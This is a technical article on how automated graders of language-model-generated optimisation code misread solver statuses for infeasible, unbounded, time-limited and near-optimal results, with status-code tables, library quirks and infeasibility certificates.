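# Solver status mismatches when grading optimisation code: infeasible, unbounded, time-limited and near-optimal results

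## What a solver returns and how a grader reads it

Mathematical optimisation means finding the best choice among those that a set of rules allows, such as the shortest delivery route or the most profitable production plan. Practitioners write the problem as equations and inequalities, then pass these to a solver, a general-purpose program that searches for the best values. Since the NL4Opt competition of 2022, researchers have been asking language models to write these formulations. To grade the results automatically, they usually run the generated program and compare the number it returns with a stored answer. This method can mark a correct program wrong when the solver returns no number, or one slightly different from the stored answer.

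### From a word problem to a grade

An optimisation model has decision variables (the quantities somebody gets to choose), constraints (the rules the choice must obey) and an objective (the quantity to make as small or as large as possible). Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, write the general form as

$$\text{minimise } f(x) \quad \text{subject to } g_i(x) \le 0, \; h_j(x) = 0,$$

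where $x$ is the list of decision variables. A choice of $x$ that satisfies every constraint is a feasible solution. A feasible solution that no other beats is optimal, and its objective value is the optimum.

Take a carmaker, loosely after an example by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ORGEval*. A sedan takes one hour of labour and brings in 20, an SUV takes two hours and brings in 50, and the factory has 81 hours. With $x$ sedans and $y$ SUVs, the model is

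$$\text{maximise } 20x + 50y \quad \text{subject to } x + 2y \le 81, \; x, y \ge 0.$$

This is a linear program because the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the variables. An SUV earns 25 per hour of labour and a sedan earns 20, so the best plan is 40.5 SUVs, which earns 2,025. If the factory can only sell whole cars, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program, in which some or all variables must take whole-number values. The best plan is then 40 SUVs and one sedan, which earns 2,020.

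Wang and colleagues describe ordinary practice as a process in which the people with the problem explain it and collect the data, analysts turn the explanation into a model, and the data are added so that a solver can work on it. In a benchmark, a language model does the analysts' part by reading the word problem and writing the optimisation model as code, which an evaluation script then runs. The solver returns a solver status, a code for why it stopped and what it has established, together with a solution and its objective value if it found one. The grader compares this output with the reference, the stored result for that problem. The candidate is the program under test and whatever it returns.

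### Where the incumbent and the bound come from

Whole-number requirements make problems much harder, and how solvers handle them explains most of what an unfinished run can return. The usual method is branch and bound, which *Mixed Integer Programming*, a primer from the commercial solver maker Gurobi, explains step by step. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the resulting linear program. For the carmaker, the best plan then includes 40.5 SUVs and earns 2,025. The carmaker can't sell half an SUV, but restoring the requirement can only remove plans, so no whole-number plan can earn more than 2,025. A value like this, which the solver has proved no feasible solution can beat, is called a bound.

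The solver then splits the problem into two branches, one with at most 40 SUVs and the other with at least 41. Every whole-number plan falls into one of them. Solving the first branch gives 40 SUVs and one sedan. Both are whole numbers, so this is the solver's first feasible plan, worth 2,020. It becomes the incumbent, which is the best feasible solution found so far. The second branch needs at least 82 hours of labour, more than are available, so the solver discards it. No branches remain to search, so 2,020 is the proven optimum.

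Now suppose that the run had stopped one step earlier, with the incumbent in hand and the second branch still unopened. For all the solver had established by then, that branch might have held a plan worth 2,025, so the bound would still have stood there. The distance between the two, relative to the incumbent, is the solver gap:

$$\text{solver gap} = \frac{|\text{bound} - \text{incumbent}|}{|\text{incumbent}|} = \frac{|2025 - 2020|}{2020} \approx 0.25\%.$$

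Some authors divide by the larger of the two values instead, which makes little difference when they are close. The plan the solver has at that moment is already optimal, but the solver has not yet proved it.

With two variables the proof takes no time, but on large mixed-integer problems a solver may run for hours or days, Wang and colleagues note. The primer gives two common reasons a run ends without proof: the problem is too hard, or the user has limited the time. Even when a run is interrupted, the optimum always lies between the incumbent and the bound, according to Gurobi's *MIP Logging*. The same page explains that the solver stops by itself once the gap falls below a preset threshold. Even a finished run can therefore end a little short of the exact optimum, and Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* accordingly defines its "optimal" status as "subject to tolerances".

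### Execution accuracy

The standard test comes from the grading of school-style maths problems, where a grader compares final answers. Xiao and colleagues explain that a language model given an optimisation problem produces a mathematical model rather than an answer, so *Chain-of-Experts*, which introduced an early multi-agent system, used a solver to solve that model and compared the solver's value with the stored one. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ORLM*, call this execution accuracy. They run the candidate's code and count it correct if its optimal value matches any reference value on file.

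Huang and colleagues chose this test because, once the answers were stored, grading needed no human and a candidate could formulate the problem in any way. The NL4Opt problems came with reference models but no optimal values, so they had GPT-4 turn the models into programs, then computed, checked and stored the solutions. *OptSkills* (2026) still describes IndustryOR, the set of 100 industrial problems that Huang and colleagues introduced, as graded this way. The grader tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a match, varies widely: 5% in *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs* (2024), 1% in *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (2026), and one part in a million for the EfficientOpt benchmark in *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

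Wang and colleagues write the test as $z(C, \theta) = z^*$, where $C$ is the candidate's code, $\theta$ is the data, and $z^*$ is the optimal value of the mathematical model "if it exists". This value is a finite number only if the problem has a feasible solution and its objective cannot improve without limit. Whoever stores the number as the optimum also needs a proof that it is optimal, because the best value found in a limited time may not be. The same conditions apply to the value from the candidate's run.

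EfficientOpt explicitly passes a candidate only if Gurobi reports an optimal status and returns a finite value that matches the reference. Li and colleagues also checked the reference values. For 543 of their 561 tasks, two different reference programs each reached proven optimality and agreed on the value. For the other 18, they relied on further runs, exact or analytic solutions, or optimality certificates. Older benchmarks are less reliable. Xiao and colleagues had eleven experts check seven of them by hand, and they found errors in at least 8% of the problems in the cleanest set and at least 54% of those in IndustryOR. Some errors were wrong reference values. Others were parameters that leave the problem with no solution, so a correct candidate has no value to return, even if the benchmark lists one.

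It takes nothing exotic to break the equation:

- A hospital ward needs two nurses on each of seven nights and has four nurses, none of whom may work more than three. That makes fourteen shifts to fill and twelve to fill them with. The problem is infeasible, and the right answer is that no such rota exists.
- A homework exercise asks how many cups of lemonade a stall should sell at a profit of 1 each, and its author forgot to limit the lemons or the customers. The problem is unbounded: for any profit somebody names, a larger one is possible.
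- A courier gives the solver five minutes to plan a round of 200 addresses. It stops early, with a route of 412 km and a proof that no route is shorter than 405 km, a gap of 1.7%.
- The cheapest feed mix for a farm costs 33.333… per sack, and the benchmark's author typed in 33.33. The candidate is slightly off the stored optimum, by about one part in ten thousand. EfficientOpt's tolerance would fail it and a tolerance of 1% would not.

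In all of these cases a grader can easily mark a correct candidate wrong, which is a false rejection. The opposite error, marking a wrong candidate correct, is a false acceptance, and it can happen in the carmaker example. Suppose the factory has 80 hours and a candidate adds an invented rule that it may build at most 40 cars in total. The correct model and the wrong one both give 40 SUVs and 2,000, so the wrong one passes. With 200 hours the correct answer would be 100 SUVs and 5,000, while the wrong model would still stop at 40. Wang and colleagues devised this example, but they let a sedan bring in 30 instead of 20. At that price the correct plan for 80 hours is 80 sedans for 2,400, so the grader would catch the mistake. With sedans at 20, a grader with a 1% tolerance would also accept the wrong model at 81 hours, since the two models then give 2,020 and 2,000.

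Li and colleagues ran 11 language models on all 561 tasks, for a total of 6,171 attempts. Gurobi reported an optimal status in 4,602 of these, but 338 of the 4,602 had the wrong value. A grader that checked only the status would have accepted all 338, because a solver solves the model it receives and has no access to the word problem behind it. The published counts group the other 1,569 attempts, 82% of all failures, under one heading that covers missing code, crashes and runs that stopped without an optimal status. Every task in this benchmark has a verified finite optimum, so an infeasible or unbounded result almost certainly meant that the model was wrong. But the same heading would also include any correct model whose run found the best solution but stopped without an optimal status, and the counts don't show whether there were none of these or hundreds.

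A grader can avoid the problem by not requiring proof of optimality. The one in *Large Language Model for Discrete Optimization Problems* (2026) counts a result as correct if it matches or beats the reference value, and records separately whether the code finished within 300 seconds. This is reasonable when the reference is only the best known value. But when the reference is a proven optimum, no feasible solution can beat it by more than rounding error, so the rule passes candidates that do so because they left out a constraint or made some other mistake.

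### Three things a task may test

Grading is difficult partly because the same number is used whether a task tests if the candidate states the problem correctly, solves it, or returns a decision that somebody could act on.

For the first of these, a grader can compare the candidate's model with a reference model without running a solver, so there is no status to misread. The NL4Opt competition did this by extracting the coefficients into matrices, and later work, including ORGEval, turns both models into graphs and checks whether they match. The comparison is strict, however, and some valid reformulations would fail. Wang and colleagues allow a candidate to rename or reorder variables and constraints, but treat even the addition of slack variables (extra variables that turn an inequality into an equation) as a different formulation.

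Two correct models of the same problem can take very different amounts of time to solve. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a company assigns departments to cities. GPT-5.5 and a human expert wrote different models with the same optimum, but GPT-5.5's needed about 178 times as much solver time. With a time limit anywhere between the two runtimes, the same grader would pass the expert's model and fail GPT-5.5's, though both are correct. That failure would be a false rejection unless speed was part of the task.

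Under Li and colleagues' own definition of the task, an optimal value is not enough when the original decisions are required. In another of their cases, several production blocks draw on one pool of labour. GPT-5.5's model has a variable for how intensively each block runs each of its modes. The expert's reference instead solves the dual, a companion linear program with the same optimal value, built around a price for labour. It is about 236 times faster, but it returns a price, and someone still has to work out the production plan from it. Both programs pass on execution accuracy, and some benchmarks give a grader little basis for checking the decisions. According to Xiao and colleagues, IndustryOR and ReSocratic store only an objective value as the answer, while MAMO also records the optimal values of the variables.

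The three questions have different answers for the ward and the courier. A candidate that proves the rota infeasible has stated the problem correctly and solved it completely, but it returns no rota because no feasible one exists. The courier's solver has not solved its problem, because it has proved only that the best route is between 405 and 412 km long, but the driver can still use the 412 km route this morning.

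## How status codes differ between solvers and modelling libraries

The programs between the solver and the grader determine whether the grader receives the courier's 412 km route. A modelling library lets a programmer write the equations in Python or another language and send them to any of several solvers. When the solver stops, it sets a status code, which the library translates into its own terms. The script then prints something, and the grader searches the printed text for a number or a word. Each step can lose information, so the printed text may not show whether the solver found a solution, whether it proved anything, or why it stopped.

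### The solvers' own codes

The table gives the nearest equivalent status codes in five solvers: the commercial Gurobi and CPLEX, the open-source HiGHS and SCIP, and CP-SAT from Google's OR-Tools. The codes come from Gurobi's manual, IBM's *Solution Status Codes by Number in the CPLEX Callable Library (C API)*, HiGHS's *Enums*, Achterberg's *type_stat.h File Reference* for SCIP, and the OR-Tools source code. The CPLEX column lists the codes for mixed-integer problems without their CPXMIP prefix. SolCount is the number of solutions a user can retrieve from Gurobi.

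| Outcome | Gurobi | CPLEX | HiGHS | SCIP | CP-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | OPTIMAL (2) | OPTIMAL (101), OPTIMAL_TOL (102) | kOptimal | OPTIMAL (1) | OPTIMAL (4) |
| Feasible but unproven, time limit aside | SUBOPTIMAL (13), or another limit with SolCount > 0 | one code per cause, such as NODE_LIM_FEAS (105) or ABORT_FEAS (113) | another limit or an interrupt, with kSolutionStatusFeasible | GAPLIMIT (25), or another limit with a solution | FEASIBLE (2) |
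| Infeasible | INFEASIBLE (3) | INFEASIBLE (103) | kInfeasible | INFEASIBLE (2) | INFEASIBLE (3) |
| Unbounded | UNBOUNDED (5) | UNBOUNDED (118) | kUnbounded | UNBOUNDED (3) | none |
| Infeasible or unbounded | INF_OR_UNBD (4) | INForUNBD (119) | kUnboundedOrInfeasible | INFORUNBD (4) | none |
| Time limit, with a solution | TIME_LIMIT (9), SolCount > 0 | TIME_LIM_FEAS (107) | kTimeLimit, with kSolutionStatusFeasible | TIMELIMIT (23), with a solution | FEASIBLE (2) |
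| Time limit, without a solution | TIME_LIMIT (9), SolCount = 0 | TIME_LIM_INFEAS (108) | kTimeLimit, without kSolutionStatusFeasible | TIMELIMIT (23), no solution | UNKNOWN (0) |

The Gurobi entries follow the manual for version 11.0, and the current manual is for Gurobi 13.0.

Solvers return different statuses when a run stops at the preset gap threshold. Gurobi returns OPTIMAL, CPLEX returns a separate code (102) for an optimum within tolerance, and SCIP returns GAPLIMIT. If Gurobi and SCIP both stop at a gap of 0.01%, a grader that accepts only "optimal" passes the Gurobi run and fails the SCIP run.

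CPLEX returns code 108 (TIME_LIM_INFEAS) when it reaches the time limit before finding a solution. The code is easy to misread as proof that the problem is infeasible, but a solution may still exist. For linear programs, CPLEX uses one time-limit code (11) whether or not it has found a solution.

CP-SAT has no code for an unbounded problem because it requires finite limits on every variable, as COIN-OR's *pulp* notes. Modelling the lemonade stall in CP-SAT therefore requires an invented maximum, say a million cups, and the solver then returns OPTIMAL with a profit of 1,000,000. If the reference status is "unbounded", no candidate that uses CP-SAT can match it. CP-SAT has no time-limit code either. A run that ends early returns FEASIBLE if it has found a solution and UNKNOWN if it has found neither a solution nor a proof that none exists. *Module Sat.Response*, which documents CP-SAT for OCaml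 users, says UNKNOWN means the solver hasn't run for long enough.

A Gurobi run that hits its time limit never gets the status SUBOPTIMAL, even if it has found a feasible plan that may not be the best one, like the courier's route. SUBOPTIMAL means that Gurobi could not satisfy its optimality tolerances, the small numerical errors it allows when it checks that a solution is optimal. TIME_LIMIT means only that time ran out. Kostja Siefen of Gurobi explained the difference in a forum thread started by szx (2015), *Does the status code SUBOPTIMAL in gurobi mean IloAlgorithm::Status::Feasible in cplex?*. He wrote that Gurobi sets only one status code when the run has finished. SUBOPTIMAL always comes with a solution, but after TIME_LIMIT the user has to read SolCount to find out whether there is one.

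In *Check feasibility when time limit is reached*, another user of Gurobi's forum suggested the cruder test of reading a variable's value and catching the error if it has none. A script that uses neither check will crash when SolCount is 0, while treating every TIME_LIMIT as a failure will discard the courier's route.

Numeric status codes are no more reliable than status names. A 2 means optimal in Gurobi, infeasible in SCIP, feasible in CP-SAT and, for a linear program, unbounded in CPLEX. OR-Tools uses one numbering for CP-SAT and another for its linear solver wrapper. *Overview of status codes per solver* (Hoogeveen, 2019) lists the wrapper's 0 as optimal and 2 as infeasible. A grader that applied this list to CP-SAT would record a run that found nothing (0) as optimal.

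SCIP's status numbers have also changed between versions. In SCIP 9.2.2, 11 meant optimal and 1 meant that the user had interrupted the run. In the current version, 1 means optimal and 11 means that the process received a termination signal. A grader that checks for 11 will therefore reject every optimal result from the current version. Gurobi recommends comparing against named constants rather than numbers, which avoids this problem if the comparison happens inside the script and not in a grader that reads its output.

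### How the libraries translate them

PuLP, a widely used Python library, defines five problem statuses in *constants.py*: Optimal, Infeasible, Unbounded, Not Solved and Undefined. None of them means "feasible but unproven" or "out of time", so PuLP has to report a time-limited result as one of these five.

PuLP's default solver, when it is installed, is the open-source CBC. If CBC runs out of time after finding a solution, PuLP reports the status as Optimal, at least in PuLP 2.7.0. CBC's own output does not describe the solution as optimal. In a log that Nicolas posted in *problem with max time limit*, CBC stopped after 20 seconds and printed "Stopped on time limit", an objective value of 20,305.8, a lower bound of 19,652.0 and a gap of 0.03. PuLP reads CBC's result from a solution file. When CBC has run out of time but found a solution, the first line of that file reads "Stopped on time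 - objective value", followed by the number.

According to its source code, PuLP 2.7.0 splits the line into words and looks up the first, "Stopped", which gives Not Solved. If the fifth word is "objective", PuLP then changes the problem status to Optimal and sets a separate solution status to "integer feasible". If CBC found no solution, the fifth word is different and the status stays at Not Solved. PuLP does not read the lower bound in either case.

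A script can read the solution status from PuLP's problem object to recover some of the information that PuLP loses. This status is 1 for a proven optimum and 2 for a feasible solution not proven optimal. But the solve command returns only the problem status, and the example in COIN-OR's README prints only that, so a script that follows the example will print "Optimal" for a run with a gap of 3%.

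This behaviour began as a fix. When Kurian (2017) raised the problem in *Not solved because of time limit*, PuLP read only the first word of the line, so it reported every time-limited run as Not Solved, even when CBC had found a good solution. Franco Peschiera proposed reading the rest of the line. Stuart Mitchell, who maintained PuLP, replied that he had not added new statuses because they would break code that relied on the old ones. The fix kept old scripts running and let them use the solutions, but it gave unproven results the same label as proven ones. In December 2023 a user opened an entry in PuLP's *Issues*, suspecting that PuLP was wrongly returning Optimal with CBC.

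As with CBC, an older version of PuLP translated CPLEX's status 107 (time limit, feasible) to Optimal, along with the codes for runs that found a feasible solution but hit a node limit, failed or were aborted.

PuLP's tests show how much the translation of status codes depends on the solver. For one unbounded problem, an older version of the test suite expects Optimal from two solver interfaces, Undefined from GLPK, Not Solved from the CPLEX, Gurobi and SCIP interfaces, and Unbounded from most of the others. A comment in the code calls the Optimal result "just plain wrong", but the test accepts it. PuLP has also changed how it reports the status "infeasible or unbounded", which the user can often resolve by solving again with different settings. An older SCIP interface reported it as Not Solved, and a pre-release of version 4.0 changed this to Undefined, according to NewReleases' *github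 coin-or/pulp 4.0.0a7*.

PuLP is now at version 4.3.1 and may translate the status of a time-limited CBC run differently than version 2.7.0 did. Anyone running a benchmark can check this by testing the installed version on a hard problem with a one-second limit.

CVXPY, another Python library, and CVXR, its counterpart for R, have made a worse mistake by reporting some timeouts as "unbounded". *Solve status* (2021) tested CVXR with the solver GLPK on a mixed-integer problem. When time ran out before GLPK had found a solution, CVXR reported "unbounded". When GLPK did have a solution, CVXR returned two statuses, "optimal" and "optimal_inaccurate", and several warnings. In *Timeout Indicator*, Barnes (2021) ran CVXPY with CBC on problems he knew had optimal solutions, and those that timed out were reported as "unbounded" or "optimal_inaccurate". Steven Diamond replied that CVXPY now had a status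 for timeouts, USER_LIMIT.

A timeout reported as "unbounded" does more harm than a missing value. If the reference is finite, the grader will mark the candidate as missing a constraint, even though the solver only needed more time. If the reference is "unbounded", a candidate that timed out on a completely different model will pass.

Pyomo, a third Python library, keeps more of the solver's information in its newer interface, which reports the reason for stopping separately from the state of the solution. The reasons include a time limit, proven infeasibility and "infeasible or unbounded", and the states include no solution, an infeasible point and a feasible one. The reason equivalent to "optimal" is named "convergenceCriteriaSatisfied", so a grader that searches the printed reason for "optimal" won't find it. Pyomo also has a convenience function that tests whether the solver stopped at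 an optimal solution and, according to Pyomo's documentation, raises an error if it didn't. If a model-written script calls that function, a run that stops at the time limit with a good solution will reach the grader as a crash.

A wrong status can also come from the solver itself. In *Couenne reports problem as optimal on time-limit*, a developer reproduced a false "optimal" status and traced it to the solver, Couenne, rather than to the software connecting it to the modelling library. No later program could have corrected the error from the status alone.

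### Reporting the reason and the result separately

MathOptInterface, the layer that connects the Julia modelling library JuMP to solvers, reports the outcome in four parts rather than as a single code. JuMP's *Solutions* describes these as why the solver stopped (TerminationStatus), how many results are available (ResultCount), and what kind of primal and dual result each one contains (PrimalStatus and DualStatus). The primal result is normally a set of values for the decision variables. The dual result belongs to a companion problem, and its values can serve as evidence about the original problem.

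If a solver had found a route for a courier by the time limit, MathOptInterface would report TIME_LIMIT, one result and a feasible primal point. If the solver had found none, MathOptInterface would report TIME_LIMIT and no results. A script can treat these cases differently without solver-specific code.

MathOptInterface also reports infeasible and unbounded problems more clearly. If a linear program is infeasible, the solver can return a certificate, which is data that others can use to verify the claim without trusting the solver. MathOptInterface then reports INFEASIBLE, with no primal solution and a certificate in the dual result. For the lemonade stall, it reports DUAL_INFEASIBLE, with a certificate in the primal result that gives a direction in which profit grows without limit. For the hospital rota, a mixed-integer problem, it typically reports INFEASIBLE with no result, so the grader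 has no certificate to check.

The CPLEX status OPTIMAL_INFEAS (code 115) helped motivate MathOptInterface's design. CPLEX returns it when it solves a simplified version of the problem to optimality but can't turn the answer into a feasible solution of the original. A library with a single status has to call this either optimal or infeasible, and both are misleading. MathOptInterface reports separately that the solve ended almost optimally and that the returned point is infeasible.

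GAMS, a commercial modelling system, similarly reports one code for the model and another for the solver. The courier's run would have the model code "integer solution" and the solver code "resource interrupt". *Solve status* describes this as almost the opposite of CVXR's approach, but notes that even GAMS has no exact match for Gurobi's "infeasible or unbounded".

A script can also lose this distinction in AMPL, another modelling language. According to Gurobi, AMPL's Gurobi interface returns 403 for a time limit with a feasible solution and 413 for one without. But the accompanying text result is "limit" in both cases, as a user complained in *Seeking Clarification on Distinguishing "Time limit, without a feasible solution*, so a script that prints only the text doesn't show whether the solver found a feasible solution. The interface also returns 301, one of the codes for unbounded problems,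 for the ambiguous result "unbounded or infeasible".

### How a correct route becomes an empty answer

Suppose that the courier's 412 km route really is the shortest, that the reference is 412, and that a language model has formulated the problem correctly for Gurobi. Its script ends like this:

```python
model.Params.TimeLimit = 300
model.optimize()
if model.Status == GRB.OPTIMAL:
    print(model.ObjVal)
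```

Gurobi stops at a five-minute time limit with an incumbent of 412 and a bound of 405. It sets the status to 9 (TIME_LIMIT), and SolCount is at least 1. The script prints the objective value only if the status is 2 (OPTIMAL), so it skips the print line and exits without an error. The grader finds no number in the output and marks the candidate wrong, although the objective value was in memory.

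The same four lines would print nothing for the hospital rota, where Gurobi returns INFEASIBLE, or for the lemonade stall. A script that crashed on its first line would print no answer either, so a grader that reads only the answer can't tell a proof of infeasibility from a typing error.

Now suppose another candidate writes the same model in PuLP 2.7.0, with a script that prints the value if the status is Optimal. CBC also finds the 412 km route before the time limit, but this time the script prints the value and the candidate passes. Both programs are correct and both runs ended without proof of optimality, so the grades differ only because of the choice of library. However, PuLP would also have reported Optimal if CBC had got only as far as 430 km. The script would have printed that value as an optimum, and a grader with a 5% tolerance would have accepted it.

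Without a status check, the script can give the grader an objective value for a problem that has no solution, because PuLP 2.7.0 copies the variable values from CBC's output file whatever the status is. For one infeasible problem, the PuLP test suite expects the status Infeasible together with the values 4, −1, 6 and 0 for the four variables.

Even a carefully written script can produce misleading output. If CBC's log is switched on, PuLP sends it to the same output as the script's answer. The results in Nicolas's log end with the running time, 20.03 seconds. A grader that takes the last number would compare 20.03 with the reference answer whenever the script itself printed nothing.

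Searching status text for words is just as risky. "Optimal" is part of "suboptimal", "optimal_inaccurate" and "ALMOST_OPTIMAL", and "feasible" is part of "infeasible". A search for "INFEASIBLE" also matches DUAL_INFEASIBLE, which MathOptInterface uses for the unbounded lemonade stall. An exact match avoids these errors but fails when the wording changes. Montagné reported such a failure in *Unknown status returned by CPLEX* (2020). PuLP's table of CPLEX messages contained only the word "optimal", so when CPLEX returned "integer optimal solution", PuLP raised an error even though the run had succeeded.

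Software updates can also leave an answer empty before the solver has started. PuLP used to include a copy of CBC under the name PULP_CBC_CMD. The current version has removed it, so a script that still calls PULP_CBC_CMD will fail, however good its model is.

A script can prevent much of this by printing the status name, solution count, incumbent and bound on separate labelled lines. Gurobi provides all four after the courier's run. The output would then show that the candidate had found a 412 km route but not proved it optimal, and the grader could apply whatever rule it has for time-limited results.

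Without those extra lines, the same script can get different grades on different days. According to a comment in the OR-Tools source, quoted in *or-tools ResultStatus Question*, the time limit makes a run unpredictable and can change a FEASIBLE status to OPTIMAL or the reverse. The four-line script might finish its proof in 290 seconds on a fast machine and print 412, but reach the limit first on a busy machine and print nothing.

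## When the correct answer is that no solution exists

The hospital ward has fourteen night shifts to fill and staff available for only twelve, so the correct answer is that every possible rota breaks a rule. A grader can't confirm this by checking a solution. For a linear program, a little arithmetic is enough to confirm that no solution exists. If the variables must be whole numbers, the proof can be enormous, and most solvers don't record it.

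### Adding up the constraints

A baker has an oven for four hours and has promised customers at least three hours' worth of bread and two hours' worth of cakes. With $x$ hours for bread and $y$ for cakes, the rules are

$$x + y \le 4, \quad x \ge 3, \quad y \ge 2.$$

Multiplying the last two rows by −1 turns them into $-x \le -3$ and $-y \le -2$, so that all three point the same way. Adding them gives

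$$(x + y) - x - y \le 4 - 3 - 2, \quad \text{that is,} \quad 0 \le -1.$$

Any plan that kept all three rules would also have to satisfy their sum. Nothing can, so no such plan exists.

The proof consists of the numbers by which to multiply the rows before adding them, here 1, 1 and 1 once the rows point the same way. Such a list is a Farkas certificate, after the mathematician Gyula Farkas. For constraints in the form $Ax \le b$, it is a list of multipliers $\lambda$ with

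$$\lambda \ge 0, \quad \lambda^{\mathsf T} A = 0, \quad \lambda^{\mathsf T} b < 0.$$

Non-negative multipliers preserve the direction of the inequalities. The other two conditions make every variable cancel and leave a false inequality between numbers. Farkas proved that every infeasible linear program has such a list of multipliers.

A solver may need hours to find the multipliers, but a checker only has to multiply and add. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) notes that rational multipliers are enough when the data are rational, so the checker can work in exact fractions, which most solvers don't use. If the cakes needed 1.0000001 hours instead of two, the sum would be 0 ≤ −0.0000001, which is still false. But a solver that accepts violations of up to 0.000001 would return a plan and report it as optimal.

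The same sum works for the ward. The seven rows that require two nurses a night add up to at least 14 shifts, and the four rows that limit each nurse to three nights add up to at most 12. Solvers typically return no certificate for the rota, but a grader can get one by dropping the whole-number requirement and solving the linear program that remains. Dropping a requirement cannot rule out any rota, so if the linear program has no solution, the ward has no valid rota.

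### One problem, two conflicts

The baker's three rules form an irreducible infeasible subsystem (IIS), a set of constraints that conflict as a group but stop conflicting if any one is removed. The baker could keep both promises with a longer oven slot, or either promise alone within the four hours.

Now suppose there is only enough flour for two hours of bread, which adds the rule $x \le 2$. This rule contradicts the bread promise without involving the oven limit, since $x \le 2$ and $-x \le -3$ also add up to 0 ≤ −1. The problem now has two IISs, one containing the oven limit and both promises, and the other containing the flour limit and the bread promise. One program might report that the oven slot is too short and another that the flour will run out, and both would be right. Hiring the oven for a fifth hour would still leave the baker without a plan, because there would not be enough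 flour.

A grader that compares a diagnosis with a single stored conflict will therefore mark down some correct diagnoses. *ORLoopBench* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026), a benchmark for repairing infeasible models, scores a diagnosis by the share of the stored conflict's constraints that it includes. If the stored conflict were the flour and the bread promise, a program that named the oven conflict would score 50%, because the two sets share only the bread promise. If the oven conflict were stored and the program named the flour conflict, it would score 33%. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have several IISs. A fairer test is to solve the problem with only the named constraints. If that problem is infeasible, the diagnosis is correct, whichever conflict is stored.

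### Why whole numbers make the proof harder

A shop buys screws in packs of two and sells them in packs of two, and its owner wants to end the day with exactly one screw. With $x$ packs bought and $y$ sold, the model is

$$2x - 2y = 1, \quad x, y \ge 0 \text{ and whole.}$$

The left side is always even, so there is no whole-number solution. Without the whole-number requirement, the linear program is satisfied by any point with $x = y + 0.5$, such as buying half a pack and selling none, so it can't have a Farkas certificate.

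Branch and bound does badly on this problem. It might start at $x = 0.5$, $y = 0$ and split on $x$. The branch with $x \le 0$ would need a negative $y$, so the solver closes it. The branch with $x \ge 1$ leads to $x = 1$, $y = 0.5$. The solver then splits on $y$, closes the branch with $y \le 0$, and reaches $x = 1.5$, $y = 1$ in the branch with $y \ge 1$. Each split closes one branch and leaves another in which both variables are half a pack larger. Since neither variable has an upper limit, the search never ends. With a limit of a million packs on each, it would end after about two million splits.

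A solver that tests for divisibility first would finish immediately, because dividing $2x - 2y = 1$ by 2 gives $x - y = 0.5$, and the difference of two whole numbers is never a half. Two candidates can therefore write the same correct model, but one solver returns INFEASIBLE in a fraction of a second while the other reaches its time limit without finding a solution or proving that none exists.

### Proofs that a machine can check

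Cheung and colleagues explain that short certificates may not exist for integer problems, and that a proof could take several forms, such as a complete branch-and-bound tree or a list of derived inequalities. Their format, VIPR, uses a list. It starts with the problem's constraints and continues with derived statements, each with the reason it follows from earlier ones. A checker reads the list from top to bottom and needs no information about how the solver found the proof.

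The format needs few rules. One allows the adding and multiplying of rows that makes up a Farkas certificate. Another allows rounding: if the left side of an inequality must be a whole number, then a right side of 0.5 can go up to 1. These two are enough for the screws:

- Half of the equation gives $x - y \ge 0.5$, which rounds up to $x - y \ge 1$.
- Minus half of it gives $y - x \ge -0.5$, which rounds up to $y - x \ge 0$.
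- The sum of the two results is $0 \ge 1$.

For branching, VIPR lets the file introduce an assumption and later discharge it. Cheung and colleagues show this with three constraints on two whole-number variables:

$$2x_1 + 3x_2 \ge 1, \quad 3x_1 - 4x_2 \le 2, \quad -x_1 + 6x_2 \le 3.$$

The proof assumes $x_1 \le 0$ and splits again on $x_2$. If $x_2 \le 0$, the first constraint fails, and if $x_2 \ge 1$, the third one does, so the proof derives $0 \ge 1$ in both cases. Because $x_2$ must be in one of these two ranges, the contradiction follows from $x_1 \le 0$ alone. The proof then assumes $x_1 \ge 1$, derives $x_2 \ge 0.25$, rounds this up to $x_2 \ge 1$ and reaches $0 \ge 1$ again. Combining the two halves removes the assumption about $x_1$. The proof takes eleven derived lines.

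*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) gives the exact conditions for a valid VIPR proof of infeasibility. The file must not list any solutions, and its last line must be a contradiction that doesn't depend on any assumptions. A contradiction that still depended on $x_1 \le 0$ would only prove that branch infeasible.

Few solvers produce these files, and Cheung and colleagues had to extend an exact-arithmetic version of SCIP to produce them. They write that without a certificate, the best many people can do is run several solvers and see whether they agree, or at least check that the returned solution is feasible and has the claimed value. An infeasible problem has no solution to check, so only the comparison between solvers is left.

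Even a perfect proof covers only the constraints in its own file. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) warns that programming errors may make these differ from the intended problem, and therefore adds a separate input checker written in the proof assistant Coq. The gap is much wider in grading, because a language model wrote the constraints. A certificate from the candidate's run proves that the candidate's model is infeasible, but not that the model matches the word problem. A proof for the reference model is more useful, because the benchmark's maintainers need to produce it only once to know that the label "infeasible" is correct for that model.

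### Four ways to answer "infeasible"

A candidate can correctly tell the ward that no rota exists without ever printing the word INFEASIBLE. The common forms differ in what they prove:

- The script prints the solver's status. This is the solver's finding about the candidate's model, within numerical tolerances, and it becomes a checkable proof only with a certificate. Some solvers stop at "infeasible or unbounded", a weaker finding that the next section takes up.
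- The script raises an exception, perhaps with the message "no feasible rota". A grader that looks only at whether the program finished will count this as a crash. The message is worth as much as the condition that triggers it. If the script raises it for every status other than OPTIMAL, a run that hits its time limit will produce the same message.
- The script compares 14 shifts with 12 before it builds a model, prints that no rota exists and stops. There is no solver status at all, but the comparison is a sound proof, and in fact the same sum as the Farkas certificate. It only works in one direction. Five nurses could cover fifteen shifts, so the check would pass, but if four of them were on leave on the same night there would still be no rota.
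- The model contains slack variables that let it break a rule at a price. It might allow a missing nurse on any night for a penalty of 1,000. The solver then returns OPTIMAL with two nurses missing and 2,000 in penalties.

Graders are most likely to get the penalised slack form wrong, because its status and number both look like the answer to a feasible problem. Yet the ward's manager would probably prefer this form, because it shows that the rota is two shifts short.

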